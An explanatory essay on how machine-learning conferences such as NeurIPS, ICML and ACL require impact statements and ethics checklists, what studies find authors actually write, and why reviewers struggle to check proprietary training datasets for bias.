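# Ethics review of machine-learning research and the limits of checking proprietary datasets for bias

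## What do machine-learning conferences ask authors to say about effects on society?

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in the field publish much of their work at large annual conferences. Since 2020, several of these conferences have asked authors to discuss how their work might affect people outside the laboratory. Some ask for an impact statement, a passage in the paper about the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Others use an ethics checklist, a fixed list of questions about research practice and social effects that authors answer and attach to the paper.

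Many of the questions concern data. A model, the program that training produces, gets most of its behavior from its training data, the examples its developers train it on. These may be captioned photographs, recorded speech or text from web pages, and the largest datasets contain billions of items. Dataset bias is a systematic skew in who appears in a dataset or in what they appear with. For instance, a set of portraits may include hardly any dark-skinned people, or a set of hospital photographs may include as many women as men but show the women as nurses and the men as doctors. A model trained on either set can reproduce the skew in its results.

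Companies train many influential models on proprietary datasets, which their owners do not let outsiders inspect. Outsiders, usually including conference reviewers, must therefore rely on the owner's disclosures or on indirect evidence to judge whether such a dataset is biased.

### How a conference decides what to publish

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a typical case. Authors submit papers without their names and do not learn who reviews them. ICML aims for three reviews of every paper, after which the authors can reply and the reviewers discuss the paper with them. The reviewers are other researchers, many of them young. They need the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a main author. For 2026, ICML planned to give each reviewer five or six submissions. Each area chair oversees several reviewers and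 recommends accepting or rejecting each paper. Area chairs must have at least the standing of a junior professor or the equivalent in industry. The program chairs run the whole process.

None of these qualifications involves ethics, law or social science. A reviewer who can find the gap in a proof may not know how a hospital or a police force would use the method. Reviewers and area chairs who see an ethical problem can therefore flag the paper for an ethics review, a second reading by reviewers chosen for the purpose.

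### What institutional review boards leave aside

Universities and hospitals had ethics committees long before machine-learning conferences began to address ethics. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it starts, and can approve a study, require changes or reject it. In the United States, IRBs work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation that covers research conducted or supported by government agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least one member whose main concerns lie outside science and at least one with no other tie to the institution.

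To approve a study, the board has to find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks to their subjects, choose subjects fairly and will seek informed consent. It also weighs the study's risks against its benefits. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The same provision lets the board count the importance of the knowledge that a study may produce, even though it should not count the harm that other people might later do with that knowledge.

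Suppose researchers pay two hundred volunteers to record their voices for a speaker-recognition system. The ethics board will review the consent form and how the researchers store the recordings, but not whether a government might later use the system to identify anonymous callers. One reason for this limit is that a local committee has no special skill in forecasting politics. Another is that a power to stop research because of its possible effect on policy would be easy to abuse. But the limit also means that no one reviews the harms that could come from how the system is later used.

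Much machine-learning research never reaches a review board. The experiments in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data and MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They involved no human subjects, so a board had nothing to approve. A company that pays for its own research may also fall outside the Common Rule. Conferences, by contrast, review every paper submitted to them, whoever paid for the work and whether or not it involved human subjects.

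### From a proposal in 2018 to a code in 2023

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists change their peer review to require authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) rests on much the same premise, that researchers can no longer simply assume their work will do more good than harm.

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, was the first large machine-learning conference to ask authors about effects on society. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) recount in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that in 2020 the program chairs asked authors for an impact statement, called a "broader impact" section, and opened a separate track for papers flagged on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues called the year an experiment. Authors had to write about ethics, and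 reviewers had to judge what they wrote, without any public guidance on which practices or outcomes counted as a problem. People who had studied the first round asked for more structure.

In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs announced an ethics checklist that every author would have to complete (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). A committee of machine-learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars wrote ethics guidelines to go with it. One part covered the harm a method might do once people applied it, and the other covered research practice. Under research practice, authors were to comment on whether their data might encode, contain or exacerbate bias against people on grounds such as gender, race or sexuality. The current guidelines have almost the same wording on this point.

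In an open-ended section, authors choose what to discuss, and reviewers have no list to check for omissions. Switching to fixed questions makes omissions visible but also encourages short answers, since authors can fill in a form faster than they can write an essay.

By 2021, four other conferences had also set ethical expectations for their authors, according to NeurIPS (2021): ACL and EMNLP in language processing, CVPR in computer vision, and ICLR in machine learning generally. The organizers of NAACL, a North American conference on language processing, added a checklist for 2022, which drew largely on the NeurIPS checklist, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. By 2024, ICML's rules referred to an impact statement, so ICML was adopting free text after NeurIPS had moved on to fixed questions.

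In April 2023 NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee responsible for it, argued for the Code in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (2023) on the practical grounds that researchers can often reduce harm by improving ordinary research practice, such as by documenting datasets better and releasing models more carefully. Reviewers that year had to treat the Code as a minimum standard for all papers.

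### The NeurIPS rules of 2026

NeurIPS no longer requires a "broader impacts" section, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must still consider the possible negative effects of their work, and they may discuss them anywhere in the paper. That discussion counts toward the nine-page limit, so it leaves less room for the experiments.

The ethics checklist is compulsory and does not count toward the page limit. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them. The checklist has sixteen items. Authors answer each one "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify every answer, even "N/A", in one or two sentences. Reviewers and area chairs see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. Most of the first eight items cover scientific reporting, such as whether the authors prove their theorems and report error bars, and the sixteenth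 covers the use of language models in the research. Items nine to fifteen cover ethics and society. The table summarizes them, based on the 2026 NeurIPS template.

| Item | What authors must answer | What "N/A" means |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of ethics | Does the research conform in every respect to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics? | The authors have not reviewed the Code |
| 10. Broader impacts | Does the paper discuss both possible positive and possible negative effects on society? | The work has no effect on society |
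| 11. Safeguards | Does the paper describe safeguards for the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse? | The paper poses no such risk |
| 12. Existing assets | Do the authors credit the creators of the data, code and models they used, and respect the license terms? | The paper uses no existing assets |
| 13. New assets | Do the authors document their new data, code or models, and supply the documentation with them? | The paper releases no new assets |
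| 14. Human subjects | Does the paper include the instructions to participants and details of their pay? | The work involved neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects |
| 15. IRB approval | Does the paper describe the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether an IRB or its equivalent gave approval? | The work involved neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects |

Item 10 developed directly from the 2020 impact section. Its guidelines list harms for authors to consider, including disinformation, surveillance, loss of privacy, and systems that make unfair decisions about particular groups. Authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. If they find a possible harm, they may also suggest a remedy, such as restricting who can obtain the model.

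NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research that is not tied to a particular application. Their authors need to point out a harmful use only if the work leads directly to it, and the template gives two examples. If a paper improves the quality of generative models, it is reasonable to point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. If a paper presents a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks, its authors need not point out that the algorithm would let people train deepfake models faster. The examples consider how directly the work leads to harm but not how much harm could result, although a faster general-purpose algorithm might well help the makers of deepfakes more than a small gain in image quality would.

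Answering "No" or "N/A" will not normally get a paper rejected. NeurIPS tells authors that a "No" is acceptable with a proper justification, and it tells reviewers to reward candor about possible harm rather than punish it. That seems sensible, since authors who expected a penalty would have reason to keep quiet. On the review form, however, reviewers can give the two highest overall scores only to papers with no "unaddressed ethical considerations", and they can give the lowest score to a paper that has some.

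The answers can be hard to interpret. In the general instructions, "N/A" means either "not applicable" or "not available", but under item 10 it means that the work has no effect on society. Rudoler and colleagues answered "N/A" to item 10. In their justification, they mention a benefit, diagnosing how a network trains with fewer resources, and concede that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shares the general risks of advancing AI. They add that none of those risks is specific to their work. This explanation is clear and candid and fits the allowance for foundational research, but it is inconsistent with item 10's definition of "N/A", because they describe effects on society and then explain why they do not dwell on them. A tally of only the one-word answers would count the paper as having no societal impact.

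#### What the Code requires on data

The checklist doesn't mention dataset bias by name, but item 9 covers it indirectly. Authors who answer "Yes" to that item declare that their research meets every clause of the Code, and three of those clauses relate to bias.

Under one NeurIPS clause, authors who collect or choose a dataset should assess how well it represents the population it is meant to represent, and communicate what they find. If they claim that a dataset is diverse or universal, they should back the claim with concrete evidence. The clause appears under "Data-related concerns", a group of points that NeurIPS says apply to both public data and internal datasets.

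The clause on bias and fairness is in a separate group, on possible harms to society. Authors should consider "any suspected biases" in their models or in the contents of their datasets, and inspect them for bias against people of a certain gender, race, sexuality or other protected characteristic. There is no exception for internal data. But because the clause refers to suspected biases, authors who suspect none could conclude that they have nothing to inspect. The clause itself also does not require anyone to publish the result, although the group opens with a general call for authors to communicate the consequences they know of or anticipate.

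Under the Code's remaining clause, researchers should document the details of their dataset or model in a structured template. The templates NeurIPS recommends include the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers describe its origin, contents and intended uses. This clause also has no exception for internal data. The matching checklist question, item 13, is narrower than the Code because authors who release no new assets may answer "N/A".

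To see how these rules apply, suppose a company's researchers submit a paper on an image generator that they trained on a billion photographs from the company's own collection and do not plan to release.

- Item 4, on reproducibility, obliges them to offer other researchers some path to reproducing or verifying the results. Limited access to the model, for example for registered users, can be enough.
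- Item 5 asks whether they give open access to their data and code. "No" is an acceptable answer.
- Item 13 does not apply, since they release nothing.
- At item 9 they answer "Yes" and add a sentence.

On a strict reading, that "Yes" is false unless the paper reports how representative the photographs are, because the Code requires authors to disclose this. But the form would not show that the information is missing. A reviewer would have to know the Code well enough to look for it, and would then have only the authors' description to judge by.

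NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate breaches of the Code at any time, including after publication. Penalties can go as far as withdrawing the paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions. The deterrent presumably works best for breaches that outsiders can detect, such as the use of a public dataset that its creators have withdrawn.

### ICML's impact statement and its stock sentence

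ICML's 2026 call for papers requires every paper to include a written statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The statement goes in a separate section before the references and does not count toward the page limit. ICML is more generous than NeurIPS in this respect, since authors can write at length without losing space for the science.

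ICML does not require substantial discussion when a paper's implications are the well-established ones of advancing the field. It supplies a statement that authors may copy word for word, which begins, "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." Authors who use it then state that there are "many potential societal consequences of our work", "none of which we feel must ...".

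This serves roughly the same purpose as the NeurIPS allowance for foundational research, and the case for it is similar. A theorist with a new bound on an error rate has little to say about society, and requiring more would produce padding. But NeurIPS requires authors who answer "N/A" to give a reason. Authors who use the ICML sentence state only that they feel there is nothing to highlight, so readers can't tell how much thought they gave the question. ICML does warn that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper, and it encourages authors to consider whether their work needs a fuller statement.

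The template for ICML papers includes the instructions for the impact statement in the place where the statement belongs. The March 2026 preprint *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still has those instructions under the heading "Impact Statement" instead of a description of the work's effects. The template's version of the stock text also differs slightly from the one in the call for papers ("none which we feel" in place of "none of which we feel"), so an exact search for one version will miss uses of the other.

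ICML sets out what authors should cover in *Research Ethics*, a page of guidelines adapted from the NeurIPS Code. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications and data, though ICML exempts some speculative risks. Bias has its own category, but ICML explains it through applications. For example, a paper about a hiring algorithm should acknowledge the risk of discrimination and ideally analyze it. The image generator from the earlier example is a less clear case because it has no single application and any skew is in the training data. A reviewer could still raise the risk of bias, because the guidelines cover risks from data and refer readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion.

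ICML is more specific about copyrighted data. Authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material must acknowledge this and address it in the impact statement, so the stock text alone would not be enough for a paper on a generative model trained on other people's photographs. ICML has no similar rule for skewed data.

For papers accepted in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission, the reviews and the authors' replies. Readers can now compare the impact statement that reviewers saw with the one in the final paper.

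### FAccT and the language-processing conferences

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is smaller and is devoted to the social side of computing. Its guide for reviewers (ACM FAccT, 2026) is based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Reviewers are to watch for problems including discrimination and bias, downstream harm, and datasets that were unethically collected or have since been retracted. If they have a concern, they first check whether the authors have already addressed it, for instance in an ethical impacts statement at the end of the paper.

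The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ask the most detailed questions about data. Authors submit papers through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), and fill in its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* (NLP is natural language processing). The paper must discuss the work's limitations and any potential effects on society, positive or negative. As at NeurIPS, the requirements are more flexible for foundational work. ARR expects many papers to be of this kind and encourages their authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. Authors who analyze bias in a model should state which definition of bias they use. Authors must discuss their work's effects on society even if an ethics board has approved it, and an IRB that follows the Common Rule will not have considered those effects.

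One section of the checklist covers the "artifacts" of the research, which include data, code and models. For question B4, authors should explain how they checked the data for offensive content and information that identifies individuals, for example with a script or by reading a sample. Question B5 is about whether they documented the artifacts, including the languages, subject areas and demographic groups represented. Question D5 covers the demographic and geographic background of the annotators, the people who labeled the data, preferably as self-reported rather than inferred by researchers.

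These questions apply to artifacts that authors used or created, whether or not they release them. Researchers at a company who trained a language model on private customer messages would therefore have to answer B5, whereas they could answer "N/A" to the matching NeurIPS item. They could answer "No" to B5 and explain that the messages are confidential. ACL Rolling Review does not treat a properly justified "No" as grounds for rejection. It desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically omit both the information and the reasons for omitting it, and it may desk-reject papers with incorrect or misleading answers.

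ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) describes a policy of publishing authors' completed forms as an appendix to every accepted paper at EMNLP 2025, one of the conferences that use the system, and at later ACL conferences. The organizers hope that authors will think harder about answers their colleagues can read. This is a modest gain for proprietary datasets, because a refusal to describe the data, and the reason for it, become part of the published paper.

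## What do authors write when they are asked?

2020 was the only year NeurIPS required every author to provide an impact statement, so that year's papers are the best record of what researchers write when they cannot skip the question. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 published papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Statements did not count toward the page limit, so a lack of space can't explain why most were short.

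### The compulsory statements of 2020

NeurIPS told authors whose work was very theoretical or general that they could say a statement did not apply. To find out how many did so, Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, or 10% of all statements, as opting out. Another 10% should not be inferred from the hard cases, because the 185 already includes some of them. The researchers found 74 statements hard to classify, such as one team's remark that its method "brings risk", with no elaboration, and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74, and 11% if they had counted them all.

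The share of authors who opted out depended heavily on the subject. It was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The average length of statements followed a similar pattern, rising from 117 words in theory to 211 in social aspects. Computer vision was a partial exception. Although vision research has obvious uses in surveillance, its statements averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language processing even without the GPT-3 paper.

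Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors emphasized the positive. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. For "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. They call this a crude proxy, and it could easily miss some of the imbalance, since an author who writes that a method might help hospitals describes a benefit without using any of the positive words.

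Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS authors by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement and just under half had spent less than one. About 16% had asked for outside help. Authors also disagreed about what NeurIPS wanted. Some discussed only the effects on their own technical field, some considered only immediate effects, and others wrote about reproducibility. With so little official guidance, authors could miss the point of the statement without meaning to avoid it.

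Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the same statements and sorted them by theme. They looked at whether authors described good or bad consequences, how specific the authors were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Specificity matters because an author who writes that a method "could affect fairness" commits to much less than one who names a group and explains how a system might fail it. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the study found that some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly.

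### When authors may leave it out

In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative effects but no longer required it. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 conference papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Discussions in the main text had a median length of 113 words, somewhat less than in 2020.

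A search for fixed phrases can miss authors who use other wording. To test for this, Liu and colleagues read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of social effects in any of them. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If one in five of the remaining papers discussed social effects, a sample of twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time. The true share could be well above a third.

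Optional statements are uncommon in related fields too. *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022) found that 90 of 572 long papers had a section on ethics at ACL 2021, the main conference in language processing. A year later the figure was 141 of 604. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers two music conferences. ISMIR, on retrieving information from music, offered authors an extra page for ethics in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. NIME, on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one.

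The largest count outside machine learning comes from computer security. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them. One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, began requiring such a discussion after these papers appeared.

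| Papers | Rule on statements | Share with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | 100%, including the 10% that opted out |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% |
| ACL 2021, long papers | Optional | 16% |
| ACL 2022, long papers | Optional | 23% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required | 98% |
| Four security conferences, 2024 | Recommended where relevant | 23% with a separate section, 27% with any discussion |

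These percentages are not strictly comparable because some researchers counted only separate sections, while others counted any passage they could find. Still, in every case where writing was optional, most authors wrote nothing.

Authors who discussed ethics had often run experiments involving people. Of the 116 security papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Much of the discussion covered consent, confidentiality and approval by an ethics board. Researchers who work with human subjects have long had to answer such questions before they start, so they already have the material. Cryptographers and image-recognition researchers usually have no such paperwork to draw on.

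### Agency and responsibility

Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 of the 768 discussions they had found. They distinguished between agency, which is whether authors write as though they could identify or reduce the harm, and responsibility, which is whether authors accept that doing so is their job. Authors can accept the job but doubt that they can do it, or have the means to act but leave the work to others.

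Authors expressed a lack of agency mainly by attributing possible harms to how others might use their work. In 33 statements (14%), they pointed to malicious users, who might make deepfakes or conduct surveillance. In 41 (18%), they warned about applying the method in conditions it was not meant for. One team working on video wrote that its approach "can be utilized for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Researchers can't control every use of a published method, but they can decide, for example, whether to release a trained model and which uses to test before publication.

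Some authors denied that there was anything to take responsibility for. In 18 statements (7.8%), they said that theoretical work has no effect on society. One team wrote that "as a theoretical work, we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts". Others acknowledged a problem but assigned it to practitioners, to future research or to their whole subfield. In one paper on clustering, the sorting of data into groups, the authors granted that clustering in general has problems with fairness and privacy but did not expect their own work to add new ones. They may well have been right, but everyone who works on clustering can say the same, and then no one examines the shared problem.

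NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, but authors discussed benefits in 84 of the statements (36%). The vast majority of those authors also described harms, and only two teams claimed that the benefits would outweigh them.

Remedies were much rarer. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 26 statements (11%) and had carried one out in five (2.2%). With a sample of this size, the true rate for remedies carried out is probably between 1% and 5%. Some of the proposals were vague. One team feared that people might use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use the method harmfully. The sentence doesn't specify who should ensure this or how. One of the five remedies carried out was a faster approximation that reduced the computing power needed to train a language-type network, and hence the environmental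 impact of training it. The authors had reason to make this technical improvement anyway.

Liu and colleagues were inferring attitudes from a paragraph of text, so they are careful to write that authors "seem" to lack agency. A researcher who had worried about misuse for months could have written the same sentence as one who mentioned deepfakes only on the night of the deadline.

### Disclaimers and familiar harms

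Benotti and Blackburn read all 90 ethics sections from ACL 2021 and noted whether authors named anyone who would benefit (74% did), anyone who might be harmed (52%) and any vulnerable group that might suffer more than others (23%). They did not grade the answers. In 20% of the sections, authors addressed none of these points. Most of these authors stated that the work carried no risk, that they had paid their annotators fairly or that an ethics board had approved the study. Benotti and Blackburn call such sections disclaimers. They see nothing wrong with a factual disclaimer, but worry that supervisors will teach new students to write the ethics section as mechanically as the acknowledgments.

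A larger collection suggests that this had already become common. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,580 ethics statements from language-processing papers of 2022 and 2023. Two of the researchers labeled each statement by type and by the concerns its authors raised. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Disclaimers were the most common type, and in over a third of the papers the authors identified no ethical issue.

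A disclaimer can also be a reasonable response when a conference asks the wrong question. At ISMIR, 6 of the 37 authors or teams who used the extra page wrote only that an IRB had approved their project. Such approval doesn't address how a music generator might affect working musicians. At NIME, most authors wrote a single paragraph about funding, conflicts of interest and informed consent, which are the topics NIME asks for in its guidelines, and their wording was close to the conference's own. Making a statement compulsory got nearly everyone to write one, and the guidelines largely determined what they wrote about.

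When authors name harms, they tend to choose familiar ones. Bias, misuse, privacy and misinformation were among the most frequent concerns in the language-processing statements. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked 200 people, some of them professionals in the field, what worried them about language technology. Members of the public mentioned many of the same concerns, but they also brought up unemployment, the replacement of people, isolation and the loss of human control, which appeared less often in the papers or not at all. The respondents came through social media and mailing lists and were mostly between 20 and 40, so they do not represent the general public. Still, the comparison indicates that authors draw the harms they name more from one another's papers than from the people who will live with the technology.

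### What authors say about their data

Bias was the most common theme in the sample of 300 NeurIPS statements from 2020, at 24%, ahead of robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). However, authors can mention bias without having looked for it. Barnett and colleagues found 29 ISMIR statements in which authors discussed at least one harm. In seven, authors mentioned bias in the training data without saying what kind, and in five, they named a skew toward Western music, sounds or voices.

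A specific statement about bias is much more useful than a sentence saying that the data may contain biases, which readers can do little with. In an unusually long statement of 1,576 words, John Thickstun and colleagues explained that their model had learned mostly from Western music and would therefore tend to complete a piece according to Western rules of composition. A musician who works in another tradition can test that claim.

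Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only 13 had an ethics statement, and just two of those statements raised copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 ISMIR statements. The researchers suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging the issue. The evidence for this is thin, since they chose nine of the 25 papers themselves and the two groups cover different kinds of work. But two papers from the set show how little a reader may learn about a large training dataset. VampNet used hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and has no ethics statement. Moûsai discloses that it used about 50,000 songs scraped from Spotify, and the code is public, which is more than many papers offer. Its ethics statement argues that the scraping was legal, but that has no bearing on whose music was included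 or missing.

Counting words or keywords can make authors look more concerned about a problem than they are. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four small open language models to list the concerns in each statement. In one statement, the authors wrote that they foresaw no significant harm and that their work would protect users' privacy, but three of the four models listed privacy or personal data as a concern. Today's stronger models would probably make this mistake less often, but a word count will always make it. The word "privacy" occurs 403 times in the 2020 NeurIPS statements, including any uses by authors who raised it only to say that there was no problem.

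### Decisions that leave no trace

All of these studies are also limited by covering published papers. The NeurIPS and ACL researchers could not read the statements in most rejected submissions, and authors whose papers were accepted may have rewritten theirs after a reviewer complained. Benotti and Blackburn found that sections in papers that had gone through ethics review were longer, 46 lines on average against 26, and that their authors discussed harms more often. The review might have caused these differences, but reviewers might also have picked out the papers with the most to discuss.

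Some of the most important ethical decisions result in no paper, so they never appear in an impact statement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas because they could find no acceptable way to study them. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but saw no ethical way to do so on a university network.

Researchers take other precautions that they often leave out of their papers. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues spoke to 16 members of a European research group that studies the internet. Part of the group's work involves sending large numbers of automated requests to other people's machines. The researchers described testing their tools in a laboratory first, slowing down their scans to avoid overloading networks, and giving operators a way to contact them. They considered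 many published ethics sections inconsistent or performative, but for practical guidance they relied more on the sections in leading papers than on formal guidelines. A paragraph that looks routine in a survey of ethics statements may therefore have shown another researcher how fast it is safe to scan. The participants in both studies had volunteered to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most researchers do.

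Authors also sometimes improve the text while leaving the research as it was. Because the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) could follow papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. It compared 446 later versions with the originals and found no change related to the concern in 217 cases. In another 153, authors had mainly changed their wording, for example by adding a limitation or toning down a claim. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17%. The study can't include projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect of the criticism. Some of the concerns may also have been mistaken and required no change. Even so, authors mainly revised the wording twice as often as they revised the research, which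 is a reason to be cautious about treating a better statement as evidence of a safer project.

### Evasion, or little to say?

Authors who write a short statement may be avoiding the question, or they may really have little to say. They could use ICML's stock sentence in either case, and nobody appears to have published a count of the ICML papers from 2024 to 2026 that contain it.

The pattern of opt-outs in 2020 supports the more charitable reading. If authors had opted out mainly from laziness, the rate should have been about the same in every field, but it was roughly 25 times higher in theory than in work on social aspects. Three quarters of the theory authors wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't need to. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper on predicting how well a trained model will handle new data, gives a good short answer in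 its checklist. Its authors explain that they propose no deployable system or generative model, and that they know of no direct path from their measure to a particular good or bad effect. A reader can check that reasoning against the paper.

Yet the same authors tested their ideas on CIFAR-10, a standard public set of small images. Liu and colleagues report that ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 had raised concerns about the use of that dataset. So researchers who have nothing useful to say about the distant effects of a theorem may still have something to say about the data in their experiments. When a conference asks for one statement covering "impact", researchers can easily address the theorem's effects and forget the data.

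Other short statements are harder to defend. The societal-impact section of *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making the long answers of language models more factual, is two sentences long. The authors see minimal potential for harm, primarily because they used publicly available datasets and models. Public availability does not justify that conclusion, because a public dataset can still be skewed and anyone can misuse a public model. The authors also do not consider the effects of the method itself, such as whether people would check a model's answers less carefully once it seemed to know its own limits.

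Benotti and Blackburn have heard colleagues say that their own work is purely theoretical and raises no ethical issues. In response, they cite a technical paper from ACL 2021 on transferring what a language model has learned from one language to others. The researchers disclosed that their method helped some languages more than others and that they could not explain why. The disclosure took a couple of sentences and no expertise in ethics, because they only had to check their own results to see who gained less.

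The charitable reading seems right for most theory but much less convincing for research that uses data about people or their work. Such research usually has something to report, and the hour or two that authors typically spent in 2020 would not have been enough to examine a dataset they had not already checked. Facts that authors could have learned only from their own project, such as which languages did worse or what share of the songs were Western, are a better guide to the difference than length. Length is a poor guide and is getting worse, because a language model can now produce a page of plausible harms in seconds.

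## How does ethics review work, and how consistent is it?

Thin impact statements matter more because no one with suitable training checks most papers for ethical problems. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers read mainly the papers that a technical reviewer or area chair has flagged, which made up between 3% and 5% of submissions from 2021 to 2023. Someone without special training therefore has to notice a possible problem before an ethics reviewer can decide whether it is real. In 2021, NeurIPS collected data on how reliable each of these two judgments was.

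### The path of a flagged paper in 2026

In the earlier example of a company that trained an image generator on a billion of its own photographs, a technical reviewer might suspect that the photographs include few dark-skinned people. She could then tick "data quality and representativeness" or "discrimination, bias, and unfairness", two of the eight kinds of major concern on the 2026 review form. Ticking either one sends the paper to ethics reviewers. NeurIPS also expects area chairs to make sure that every questionable paper is flagged.

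Reviewers should flag a paper for ethics review only over a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct, and they should not lower their score while they wait for the answer. If they are already certain of a major problem, they skip the ethics review, describe the problem in their ordinary review and alert the area chair. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. Another example is a paper that fails to discuss how people could misuse its method, in which case the committee must decide whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper. Skipping the ethics review saves time, but it leaves some ethical decisions to people chosen for their technical knowledge.

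The ethics reviewers are volunteers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers, either during two weeks in July or in an emergency period that ended on August 13. The reviewers describe the risks they see and recommend ways to reduce them. For the image generator, they might ask the company's researchers to report the range of skin tones in a sample of the photographs.

Authors can read the ethics reviews, without the reviewers' names, and reply to them. They can't submit a revised paper at this stage, so the committee has to judge the changes they promise. NeurIPS does not publicly label a submission as flagged, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from embarrassment over a mistaken flag, but outsiders who study the published reviews see only the ones that authors chose to release.

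Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The technical reviewers and the area chair weigh the ethics comments along with other factors. In extreme cases, the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, even if the science is good. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and reserves them for gross violations of its Code of Ethics. In past cases, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

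### Flags and outcomes by year

In the 2020 pilot, ethics reviewers saw only papers with a good chance of acceptance on technical grounds. Accounts differ on whether the program chairs could reject a paper that year for ethical reasons alone. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS did not give the chairs this power until 2021.

Detailed figures are available from 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those unlikely to be accepted. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and a report by NeurIPS (2023) cover the next two years. In the table, "datasets" means the conference's separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

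| Year and source | Papers flagged | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Bengio and colleagues | 265 of 9,122 in the main track (2.9%), plus 10 in datasets | Main track: 8 conditional acceptances, all later accepted, and 1 rejection on ethical grounds. Datasets: 1 rejection, partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022, Luccioni and colleagues | 419 in the main track and 81 in datasets, 500 in all | Main track: 103 with no apparent issue. Datasets: 31 with confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |
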